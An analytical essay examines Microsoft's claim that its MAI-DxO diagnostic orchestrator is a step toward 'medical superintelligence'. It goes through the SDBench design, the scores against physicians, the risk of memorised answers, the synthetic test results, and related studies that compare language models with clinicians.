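# Does outperforming physicians on a benchmark amount to medical superintelligence?

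## What Microsoft claimed and the terms needed to judge it

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a research system that diagnoses written patient cases by asking questions and ordering tests one after another. Microsoft's artificial intelligence division, Microsoft AI, presented it on 30 June 2025. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a series of difficult published cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". On 22 October 2026 the journal Science published a revised study with a second set of cases, and Microsoft AI released an accompanying post, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

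Microsoft put the word "superintelligence" in the titles of both posts. Philosophers usually use the word to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, which requires much more than correct diagnosis. Whether Microsoft claimed that much depends on its exact wording, which is hard to judge without some terms from computing and medicine.

### Language models and benchmarks

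MAI-DxO runs on a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of language from trillions of words. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains that such a model answers a question one word at a time by predicting what should come next. A newer type, the reasoning model, works through a problem in steps and checks its work before answering. OpenAI's o3, which gave Microsoft its best score in 2025, is a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI did not build for medicine.

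MAI-DxO is a layer on top of a base model such as o3. It makes the model act as a panel of physicians with different roles: some propose diagnoses, others choose tests or look for inconsistencies, and a further step checks the cost. King and Nori write that the arrangement works with any language model and improved every model they tried. So when Microsoft says that "MAI-DxO" beat physicians, the result is due partly to the panel and partly to the base model used.

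A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Early medical benchmarks came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the test that physicians must pass to practise in that country. Within three years language models reached near-perfect scores on it. King and Nori consider those scores flattering, because multiple-choice questions reward memory over understanding, and they wanted a harder test. (A benchmark is also different from training material. Fortune (2025) wrote that MAI-DxO "is trained using" the licensing exam, but King and Nori mention the exam only as an older yardstick.)

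Microsoft built its harder test from vignettes, which are written patient cases selected and edited so that a reader can solve them from the text. The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts to include, and that decision is a large part of a doctor's work with a live patient. Microsoft used clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), which each week prints a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital with its confirmed diagnosis. King and Nori count these cases among the most demanding in clinical medicine and note that they often take several specialists to resolve. Microsoft turned 304 of them into step-by-step exercises and named the result the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench).

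### Diagnosis, generalists and management

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis by choosing questions and tests one after another, starting from little information. King and Nori give the example of a patient with cough and fever. Influenza, bronchitis, pneumonia or, less often, tuberculosis could explain both symptoms. Doctors call this list of possible diseases the differential diagnosis. Each answer or test result makes a disease on the list more likely or rules it out. After blood tests and a chest X-ray, the doctor may feel confident enough to diagnose pneumonia.

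When an exam presents all the findings at once, the test-taker doesn't have to gather them. Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In SDBench, the player doesn't get that summary at the start of each case, but the facts they then obtain still come mostly from a written record.

The comparator, meaning the people against whom Microsoft measured its system and the conditions they worked under, matters as much as the cases. In 2025 it was 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain who had no access to colleagues or textbooks. In 2026 it was generalists, some of whom could use textbooks and the internet. A generalist, such as a family doctor or a general internist, handles a wide range of conditions across ages and organ systems, while a specialist, such as a rheumatologist, knows one group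 of diseases in depth. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that specialists or teams usually take on cases this hard, and that the study included neither.

Diagnosis covers only identifying the disease and the inquiry needed to do so. Management covers everything else doctors decide about a patient, including treatment, monitoring, referral and follow-up. Once the patient with the cough has a diagnosis of pneumonia, somebody still has to ask about allergies, choose an antibiotic, decide whether to admit the patient to hospital, and schedule a check that the fever has gone. Two patients with the same diagnosis may need quite different plans if, for instance, one is thirty and the other is ninety and frail.

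Researchers can test management separately from diagnosis. According to the Hindustan Times, Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center did so in a 2026 study of an earlier OpenAI model, using cases in which the task was to decide what to do next. SDBench scores only the final diagnosis and the total price of the tests, so a perfect result would not show whether a system can choose the right antibiotic, for example.

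### Three claims of different strength

These terms separate three claims that readers of the headlines could easily confuse. The most modest is that MAI-DxO beat a group of physicians on a test. A bolder claim is that this result is a step on the path to medical superintelligence, and the boldest is that the system is already medically superintelligent. Each claim needs different evidence. Whether the first holds depends on the design of the test. The second adds a prediction about where the research leads, and it is difficult to refute because a step can be of any length. The third would need a definition of medical superintelligence and evidence from every part of medicine that the definition covers.

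Microsoft made the claim about the test without hedging. King and Nori give 85.5% for MAI-DxO with o3, against a mean of 20% for the physicians on the cases they completed. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, repeated the comparison in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology and said he had never in his career seen so wide a gap between human and machine performance. In October 2026 Microsoft made a more restrained claim, which Lapid reports as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026) gives scores of about 83% for the system, 36% for physicians with reference material and 22% for physicians without it. The ratio is therefore smaller more because the physicians had reference material than because the system scored lower.

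Microsoft also claimed to have taken a step toward medical superintelligence, and its executives used the word "step" fairly consistently. In June 2025 Suleyman wrote on LinkedIn, "We're taking a big step towards medical superintelligence," according to Quartz's *Microsoft says new AI beats doctors at medical diagnosis*. He also spoke to WIRED of "a genuine step", as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*. King and Nori used "superintelligence" only in their title, and wrote of the work, "For us, this is just the first step." After the Science paper, Suleyman again called the result a step toward medical superintelligence, according to UA.News.

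Microsoft did not claim to have achieved medical superintelligence. Its executives place it in the future whenever they give a timeframe. In a post of 6 November 2025, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’*, Suleyman expected its "arrival" in "the next few years". Almost a year later, the timeframe was the same. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), a Polish report, quotes him telling The Verge that within the next few years Microsoft would build something that nobody could tell apart from human ability. Taken literally, that describes a machine as good as people, which is less than a superintelligence, but the quote is translated, so its exact wording is weak evidence. DonanımHaber's *Microsoft*, a Turkish report from the same month, describes medical superintelligence as the company's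 goal, a system able to surpass the best human experts and health systems, and treats the Orchestrator as one part of the effort.

Some of Microsoft's statements come closer to claiming superintelligence. The strongest in the 2025 post is that AI can show reasoning capabilities that, across many aspects of clinical work, would "exceed those of any individual physician". King and Nori support this by arguing that no single doctor can span the whole NEJM series, while a machine need not choose between breadth and depth. That is plausible, but a rheumatologist could outdo the system on a rheumatology case without spanning the series, and Microsoft did not test specialists against it in their own fields. The statement is still a claim of superhuman diagnostic reasoning, which falls short of superintelligence.

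Suleyman's own explanation of the term makes it harder to distinguish a step toward medical superintelligence from its arrival. Antera News' *Microsoft's AI Health Research Nears 'Medical Superintelligence' Breakthrough* (2025), an anonymous repost and so a weak source, reports that he offered a "simple way to understand medical superintelligence", describing it as a model that is "multiple times" better. A fourfold lead on one benchmark might already meet that loose standard. Suleyman did not draw that conclusion, and in the same story he calls the research one step closer. He also set a much higher standard in his November post, including expert-level performance across "the full range of diagnostics" and capable planning in working clinics.

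The nearest thing to a claim that medical superintelligence has arrived is a reporter's paraphrase. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* has Suleyman hailing the 2026 data as "definitive proof that transformative clinical artificial intelligence has arrived". The paraphrase is probably based on a remark to The Verge, relayed in Mynet's *Microsoft’un yapay zekâsı doktorları geride bıraktı! Doğruluk oranı yüzde 83*, that AI's long-standing promise to improve health had "finally" come true. That is a large boast for a system that no hospital yet uses in routine care, but "transformative" does not mean "superintelligent". Some journalists went further than Microsoft had. In July 2025, Alanskas wrote of MAI-DxO in Fast Company's South African edition that the company's staff "call it 'medical superintelligence.'"

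### Microsoft's own disclaimers

King and Nori also state the work's limits in the post that makes the claim. They describe SDBench and MAI-DxO as research demonstrations "not yet approved for clinical use", and say approval would come only after safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. They add that further testing must show how the system does on "more common, everyday presentations", which make up most of what a family doctor sees. A system that excels at diagnosing rare diseases could still do badly on common ones, for example by suspecting a rare disease in a patient with a cold. CPC cases would not reveal this fault because their answers are seldom common diseases.

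The second set of cases in the 2026 study partly fills this gap. The system again outscored the physicians, by 80% to 47%, on 325 encounters from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. However, these patients were all ill enough to be admitted, so the set excludes minor complaints such as a sore knee or a lingering cough. Spider's Web lists further limits that the researchers acknowledged in October 2026. The cases were text, with no medical images to interpret. The system was not tested on patients who described their symptoms incompletely, and nobody followed patients' health over time. KultureGeek points out that publication in Science does not authorise clinical use, and that Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which will enrol patients first and then record what happens. Patients there will talk to the system directly, while physicians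 assess them independently.

In answering whether AI will replace doctors, King and Nori write that clinical roles are "much broader than simply making a diagnosis". Doctors also have to navigate ambiguity and win the trust of patients and families in a way that "AI isn't set up to do". King and Nori therefore present the technology as a complement to health professionals. That position is sensible, but it fits poorly with a title that includes "superintelligence", because by Microsoft's own account even a flawless diagnostician would have mastered only part of a doctor's role.

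The claim therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the test shows superhuman diagnosis, meaning diagnosis better than the best people could manage under fair conditions. However superintelligence is defined, the evidence for this could turn out to be weak because of who the physicians were or what they could look up. The second is whether superhuman diagnosis would be medical superintelligence. Strong evidence of superhuman diagnosis would not settle this, because the patient with pneumonia would still need treatment after a correct diagnosis.

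## How the diagnostic test worked and what it found

Whether the test shows superhuman diagnosis depends on what the physicians and computer systems had to do, how Microsoft scored them and which cases each of them worked on. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that accompanied the first announcement, describes all three. SDBench contains 304 consecutive CPC cases from 2017 to 2025, and a physician or a computer system worked through each one by exchanging text messages.

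### One case from start to finish

An SDBench case opens with an abstract of two or three sentences. The person or AI being tested can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a specific test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers. Microsoft used o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and gave it the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, along with rules that physicians had devised. Under these rules, the Gatekeeper returns only what a doctor could learn from the question or test. It does not interpret results, and it rejects vague requests. A player has to order a complete blood count, for example, because "blood work" is too broad. The Gatekeeper reveals a finding that by itself identifies a disease only if the player orders the exact test for it.

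Nori and colleagues print one transcript in full. The patient was a 63-year-old woman, and MAI-DxO worked the case on 26 June 2025, the day the NEJM published it. The opening abstract mentioned shortness of breath, swelling, and thickened soft tissue behind the abdominal cavity, in the middle of the chest and around the heart and blood vessels. MAI-DxO started with fifteen questions in three batches of five. The first batch established that the breathlessness had developed over two months and that the woman was also unusually thirsty and urinating a lot. The second covered her joints, work, travel, habits and family history. The third included a question about previous scans, and the Gatekeeper returned the findings of two CT scans and an MRI, which showed thickened tissue surrounding both kidneys and the aorta.

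MAI-DxO then ranked three possible diseases. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that forms scar-like masses, was first. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes accumulate in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. The system ordered some cheap general blood tests and a test for the IgG4 antibody, which is often high in IgG4-related disease. The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top. MAI-DxO next ordered a biopsy of the thickened tissue, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. Before accepting this diagnosis, the software prompted the model to consider whether any further test might overturn it. The model repeated the diagnosis, which matched the NEJM's.

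### Pricing the tests and judging the answers

The software also adds up the cost of each case. Each $300 visit covers any number of consecutive questions and ends when the player orders a test, so the fifteen questions in the transcript cost $300. To price a test, a language model translates the order into the billing codes that American clinics use, and the software looks up those codes in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of requested tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest. Nori and colleagues regard the totals as first-order approximations, which leave out costs such as the patient's travel and the time a physician spends reporting on a scan.

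The pricing rule makes questions cheaper than tests, sometimes by a lot. MAI-DxO obtained the CT and MRI findings by asking about earlier scans, so they cost nothing beyond the visit, although somebody had paid for them. Physicians could ask about earlier scans too, but a participant who does so every time will appear to spend less than one who orders new scans. Some of the savings in SDBench may therefore exist only because it leaves out the cost of earlier scans.

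A second language model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one. Microsoft used o3 for this and gave it the case file and a five-point scale written by physicians:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same as the published diagnosis, or more specific, with nothing wrong or unrelated added |
| 4 | The core disease is right, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong; management would stay largely the same |
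| 3 | The right general category, with a major error in cause, site or specificity, or with an unrelated diagnosis added |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common; the answer would misdirect the investigation |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on the answer would probably harm the patient |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that a doctor acting on such an answer would treat the patient much the same way. Answers worded differently can therefore both count as correct. For example, one physician might write "bacterial endocarditis" and another might name the bacterium that infected the heart, but both would choose the same treatment.

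To check the Judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves. Half came from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from the physicians in the study. The graders and the Judge disagreed about whether an answer was correct in only five cases, and in four of those the Judge had been the stricter. Nori and colleagues express the agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

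where p_o is the share of cases on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 for the physicians' diagnoses and 0.70 for the system's. The second figure looks worse than it is. When most answers in a set are correct, two graders agree often by chance alone, so a handful of disagreements pulls kappa down sharply.

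### The panel and its budget settings

MAI-DxO is a panel of five roles, all played by a single base model. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the top diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a round of debate, the panel decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

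One case shows how the panel can help. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning inside the hospital in the first round because of the timing. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. Nori and colleagues chose this example, so it is little evidence of how often the panel helps.

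Microsoft ran MAI-DxO at five settings. At the cheapest, the panel diagnoses from the opening abstract alone, and at the next it may ask questions but not order tests. The budgeted setting tracks spending against a maximum and lets the panel cancel tests after seeing their estimated price. The unconstrained setting doesn't track spending. In the ensemble setting, several unconstrained panels work on the same case independently, and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. The ensemble's cost includes every test any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once. A real patient diagnosed this way would have to undergo all of those tests.

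### Scores and spending in 2025

The 85.5% that Microsoft publicised came from the ensemble setting. The preprint gives these averages for the main players:

| Player | Cases | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 most recent | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | all 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | all 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, lower-cost setting | all 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
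| MAI-DxO with o3, unconstrained | all 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | all 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, whereas the models' scores are averages over all 304. Seventeen of the physicians were in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They completed about 36 cases each, which produced 764 diagnoses. On a typical case they spent 11.8 minutes, asked between six and seven questions and ordered about seven tests. Microsoft barred them from using search engines and other online sources so that they couldn't look up the published cases. The best physician solved 41% of cases, a lower share than GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, solved with a basic prompt.

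Nori and colleagues found that the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not favor MAI-DxO. With o3, it scored 83.9% on the recent cases, or 47 correct answers out of 56.

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO delivered higher accuracy and lower testing costs than physicians. Its lower-cost configuration did both, solving 79.9% of cases and spending about a fifth less than the physicians. But the highest score, 85.5%, came from a different configuration, the ensemble, which spent about 2.4 times as much as the physicians.

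The physicians sent their questions and tests one at a time, while MAI-DxO normally sends them in batches. An appendix to the preprint has a closer comparison, in which Nori and colleagues made the system work one request at a time on the same 56 cases. Its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average bill fell from $5,084 to $3,991, which is still about a third more than the physicians spent per case. Dividing each average bill by the matching accuracy gives a cost per correct diagnosis of roughly $4,800 for the system and $14,900 for the physicians. The system's figure is lower mostly because the physicians were so often wrong.

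### The revised study of 2026

For the study in Science the base model was GPT-5, according to SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, a Czech report, and Microsoft says that the results held up with the newer GPT-5.5. The scores below combine the Czech report's figure for physicians without references with the more exact numbers in IBTimes UK:

| Case set | MAI-DxO | Generalists with references | Generalists without references |
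|---|---|---|---|
| 304 CPC cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | about 22% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | – |

Anews' *Microsoft ai outperforms doctors in medical diagnosis study* (2026) reports that, on the CPC cases, the system was about 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up and 3.7 times as accurate as those who could not.

The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, Microsoft selected 488 admitted patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went directly to intensive care. Microsoft used 325 of the records for the published scores and kept the other 163 for development.

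Clinicians reviewed 71 of these cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%), a high error rate for an answer key. The diagnosis in a hospital record is whatever the treating team entered, while specialists have confirmed a CPC diagnosis and discussed it in print. If the other cases contain errors at a similar rate, some correct answers from both the system and the physicians were scored as wrong. Some of the corrections may have been small, and the reviewers may have picked doubtful cases, so the true rate could well be lower. Even so, a difference of a few points on this set deserves little weight, though such errors can't easily explain the 33-point gap between the system and the physicians.

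The reported costs are harder to reconcile. IBTimes UK relays Microsoft's claim that the tests MAI-DxO selected cost between one-half and one-third as much as the physicians' tests. UA.News reports that GPT-5 working alone cost about $8,400 per CPC case and that MAI-DxO reduced this by about $3,000, to roughly $5,400. If Microsoft's claim were based on that figure, the physicians would have spent more than $10,000 per case, over three times their average in 2025. The claim more likely refers to a cheaper setting. SMARTmania mentions one that reached 81% accuracy at less than half the price of the approaches Microsoft compared it with. As in 2025, the highest accuracy and the largest saving probably come from different configurations.

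### How much of the result comes from the base model

A general-purpose model with a short prompt achieved most of these results without the panel. In 2025, o3 alone solved 78.6% of the CPC cases. The unconstrained panel raised this by 3.3 points, a gain too small to be statistically significant, while cutting the average bill by about 40%. Only the ensemble produced a significant gain in accuracy over o3. The gap between the physicians and the ensemble was about 66 percentage points, and o3 without any panel already accounted for 59 of them. (The machines' scores cover all 304 cases and the physicians' only 56, so the split is approximate.)

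The 2026 figures for GPT-5 are similar. UA.News reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the CPC cases alone and about four points more with the MAI-DxO orchestrator, and that the orchestrator did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. The base model again accounted for about nine-tenths of the lead over physicians who had references.

Weaker models gained more from the panel. In the 2025 preprint, it added an average of 11 points across models from six families. In the later study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model from Google, rose from 46.4% to almost 69%, still well below GPT-5 working alone. Inc. Russia, a Russian business outlet, likewise says that choosing a stronger model made more difference in the study overall than adding the orchestrator.

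Orchestration may remain useful as base models improve, despite what one might expect from these numbers. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and which was one of the strongest models in the study, solved only 72% of the CPC cases alone, fewer than the older GPT-5. With the MAI-DxO panel, it solved almost 87% at a slightly lower cost. A possible reason, which Nori and colleagues had suggested in their preprint, is that a model given a bare prompt may fall back on habits from its general-purpose training, and a structured panel may override them. On the emergency cases, however, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

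According to Inc. Russia, Microsoft responds that gains naturally shrink as a model approaches the highest score a test allows, and that orchestration also helps balance accuracy against cost. The first point is plausible for the emergency cases, where errors in the answer key may put the highest possible score well below 100%. The second fits the CPC results better than the emergency results, where costs did not improve either. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of orchestration, because the unaided models had little guidance. In 2025 they received a minimal prompt that told them to ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis, and GPT-5 also worked from a short basic prompt. A single model told to rank the possible diseases and look for contrary evidence might have closed part of the gap without a panel.

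The results are therefore more informative about general-purpose language models than about Microsoft's panel. They are also somewhat behind the state of the art, because the study did not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, as SMARTmania notes.

### Whether the models had already read the cases

The NEJM publishes every CPC case with its diagnosis, so a model trained on a case might reproduce the answer, whereas a physician would have to work it out. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal's paywall reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the articles, or discussions of them, could have been in the training data through some other source.

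The development team's main safeguard was the set of 56 recent cases, which it did not see or run any version of the system on until it had finalised its methods. This guards against tuning the panel to the particular cases in the benchmark. The set also helps check for memorisation, because the NEJM published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended. If recall had produced the high scores, accuracy should have dropped on the new cases, but it did not, and the panel kept its advantage over unaided models.

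This is good evidence, with two reservations. One caption in the preprint describes the recent cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text describes only most of them that way. The sample is also small. With 47 of 56 cases correct, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%, so the data are compatible with a moderate drop caused by the loss of memorised answers, but not with a drop to the physicians' level. The case of the 63-year-old woman is a cleaner check, since MAI-DxO solved it on the day of publication, but it is a single case.

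This safeguard is weaker for newer models. The NEJM had published the 304 cases by the summer of 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could have trained on text from after that date. Memorization is therefore harder to rule out for its CPC scores than for o3's. GPT-5.5 did worse alone than GPT-5, which would be unexpected if it simply remembered more answers, but a single comparison is weak evidence. The emergency cases provide better evidence against memorization. The system still solved 80% of them, although they are hospital records rather than published teaching cases, so a model is much less likely to have read an expert's explanation of the answer.

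Outside researchers may soon be able to test this themselves. Microsoft had not released SDBench in 2025, but SMARTmania reports that the company is now releasing it as open source, although only for selected NEJM cases. Another team could use the same software on CPC cases published after a given model's training ended.

### A language model as both patient record and judge

SDBench uses language models to supply the facts and mark the answers, and in 2025 all of these models came from OpenAI. The Judge was o3, also the base model behind the best score. A model might give higher marks to answers in its own style.

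The check by Microsoft's physicians addresses this, because half of the diagnoses they graded came from the o3-based system. The Judge was too strict in four of the five disagreements. Even if all five had concerned that system and the Judge had wrongly passed each one, the system's score on the 56 cases would have been about nine points too high. An outside panel would be more convincing than Microsoft's own staff, but the staff would need to have made a very large number of errors to account for a gap of more than 60 points.

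Findings missing from the case file are a harder problem for the Gatekeeper, because no published case records the result of every test a player might order. In early trials the Gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available", from which players could infer that the real doctors had not pursued that line of investigation. Microsoft therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without telling the player that it was synthetic. Libnanews describes the same practice in the 2026 study. For the preprint, physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, both real and synthetic. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and, after discussion, judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

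In the printed transcript, 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers about the 63-year-old woman are labelled "synthetic", meaning that the Gatekeeper invented them. They include the normal IgG4 level that counted against the leading diagnosis, the appearance of the biopsy under the microscope and the X-rays of the legs. The BRAF mutation and the scans were real, so the published record did support the correct diagnosis. But the panel had written in advance that a particular biopsy result would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and the Gatekeeper, which had the final diagnosis in its file, then produced that result. Earlier it had invented a prescription for a hormone drug and, when MAI-DxO asked about it, a confirmed diagnosis of central diabetes insipidus. That condition, a known complication of Erdheim-Chester disease, causes thirst and heavy urination, which matched the woman's real symptoms.

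Each of these results is one a doctor might well have found, so none is a leak in the sense the reviewers were looking for, but the results are too tidy. Real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue, and real X-rays can look normal in a patient who has the disease. When a model that knows the answer writes the missing results, a test for the right disease will tend to come back positive and a test for the wrong one negative. Physicians and machines faced the same Gatekeeper, so this does not by itself favour either. It does help players who think of the right disease early and order the test that textbooks recommend, which language models do very well. The absolute scores may therefore be higher than the same players would reach with tests that sometimes fail.

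## The case that the results are a step towards medical superintelligence

One system solved more than twice as many hard cases as physicians with reference material. Tidy test results may raise everybody's scores in SDBench, but they don't easily explain that gap. Microsoft's executives attribute it to the system's ability to combine kinds of expertise that no person can combine. If they are right, the result is evidence about medicine in general and not only about one benchmark.

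### Breadth and depth in one system

King and Nori note that physicians divide into generalists and specialists because nobody has time to learn every specialty in depth. AI, they write, "can blend both breadth and depth of expertise". The CPC cases come from many specialties, and a single system solved more than four-fifths of them. Its lead over physicians held up in peer review, on a second set of cases and against physicians who could look things up. Stronger base models have also tended to score higher, and several companies are competing to build them. On this view, no new scientific idea is needed, only further engineering and validation.

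Suleyman compares MAI-DxO with systems he worked on years ago, which took a single radiology exam and predicted whether it showed cancer. "That was the most we could do", he says in his interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. MAI-DxO asks for a history, chooses tests and names a specific disease. For King, the motive is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply, which he considers the biggest problem in healthcare, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. A patient who lives hours from the nearest rheumatologist would gain a lot from a machine with the knowledge of a rheumatologist and every other specialist.

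The premise about individual physicians is true, but it makes the comparison easy to win. Suppose medicine had ten specialties with equal numbers of cases, and each specialist solved 90% of the cases in their own field and 20% of the rest. Every specialist would average 27%. A machine that solved 80% in every field would score about three times as high, but do worse in each field than the specialist to whom a hospital would refer the patient. These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's results can't rule out such a pattern, because its physicians were generalists who worked alone. Hospitals already combine breadth with depth by referring patients, so a system that spans all of medicine should be compared with a referral network. A machine that only matched such a network would not be superhuman, but it would be very valuable, because referral networks are slow and expensive.

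### Five experiments on written cases

The most detailed support from other researchers comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), whose *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* appeared in Science about six months before Microsoft's paper. They tested o1-preview and o1, OpenAI reasoning models from late 2024 that predate o3, and used no panel of simulated physicians. The study is only partly independent of Microsoft because Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, co-wrote both it and the SDBench preprint, although its funding came from public agencies, universities and foundations.

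Five of the six experiments used written cases and o1-preview. In most of them the physicians' scores came from earlier studies.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for CPC cases | 143 | Correct disease on the list in 78.3%, in first place in 52% | Less accurate on a shared subset of 101 cases |
| Write up the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, in four stages | Perfect marks for 78 of 80 answers | Fully qualified: 28 of 80; in training: 16 of 72 |
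| Choose the next steps in management | 5 | Median score 89% | 34% with ordinary references, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnose vignettes that nobody had released publicly | 6 | Median score 97% | 74% with ordinary references, 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4, and much better than clinicians on one heart case | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied far more |

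The management result matters most to Microsoft's argument because SDBench doesn't test management. After adjusting for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model scored 48 points higher than physicians who used ordinary references. If that figure is sound, a general-purpose model that excels at diagnosis also excels at deciding what to do next, though nobody built it for either task.

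The scoring makes the figure hard to take at face value. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to Science, allenlimd points out that the marking scheme mostly adds points for each item mentioned and rarely subtracts any. One question, about a patient losing weight, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests lose no points. A physician who writes a short, well-chosen plan therefore can't collect as many points as a model that lists everything. On a CPC case that turned out to be Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

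Long answers probably don't account for the whole lead, because GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that also writes at length, scored only 42% under the same scheme. The letter also fairly objects that the physicians' scores came from earlier publications with different graders. But those physicians worked on the same management cases, in a randomised trial of 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The model probably does write better management plans than those physicians did, but five cases and a generous marking scheme can't establish by how much.

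On other tests, the model's lead was smaller or absent. The estimated difference on the unreleased vignettes was 20 points, but with only six cases it just missed statistical significance. In the teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider at once, appeared on each list at triage. The model listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the physicians did.

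### Real patients at three points in their care

The sixth experiment used real patients and is the strongest. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, says the team randomly chose emergency patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period. The published analysis covers 76 of them. The team copied text from each patient's record at three points and gave it to o1, GPT-4o and two experienced internists. Each listed up to five diagnoses. Software put all the lists into one format, and two other physicians graded them without knowing who had written which. The graders usually couldn't identify the source. One answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

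The scores show how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This experiment avoids the worst problems of the others. The physicians did their work for this study, long lists gave no advantage, and nobody had rewritten the records into a teaching case. The model still outperformed the physicians, but by a much smaller margin than MAI-DxO did. It beat the better physician by nine patients out of 76 at triage and by two at admission.

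The gap was 33 points on Microsoft's emergency cases, which came from the same hospital. Microsoft used a newer model and required a single answer, which could explain part of the difference. The format likely contributed too, because Microsoft's physicians had to get each fact by exchanging messages with a program, while these two physicians read notes, as doctors do every day. Some of MAI-DxO's lead may therefore come from SDBench being awkward for people to use.

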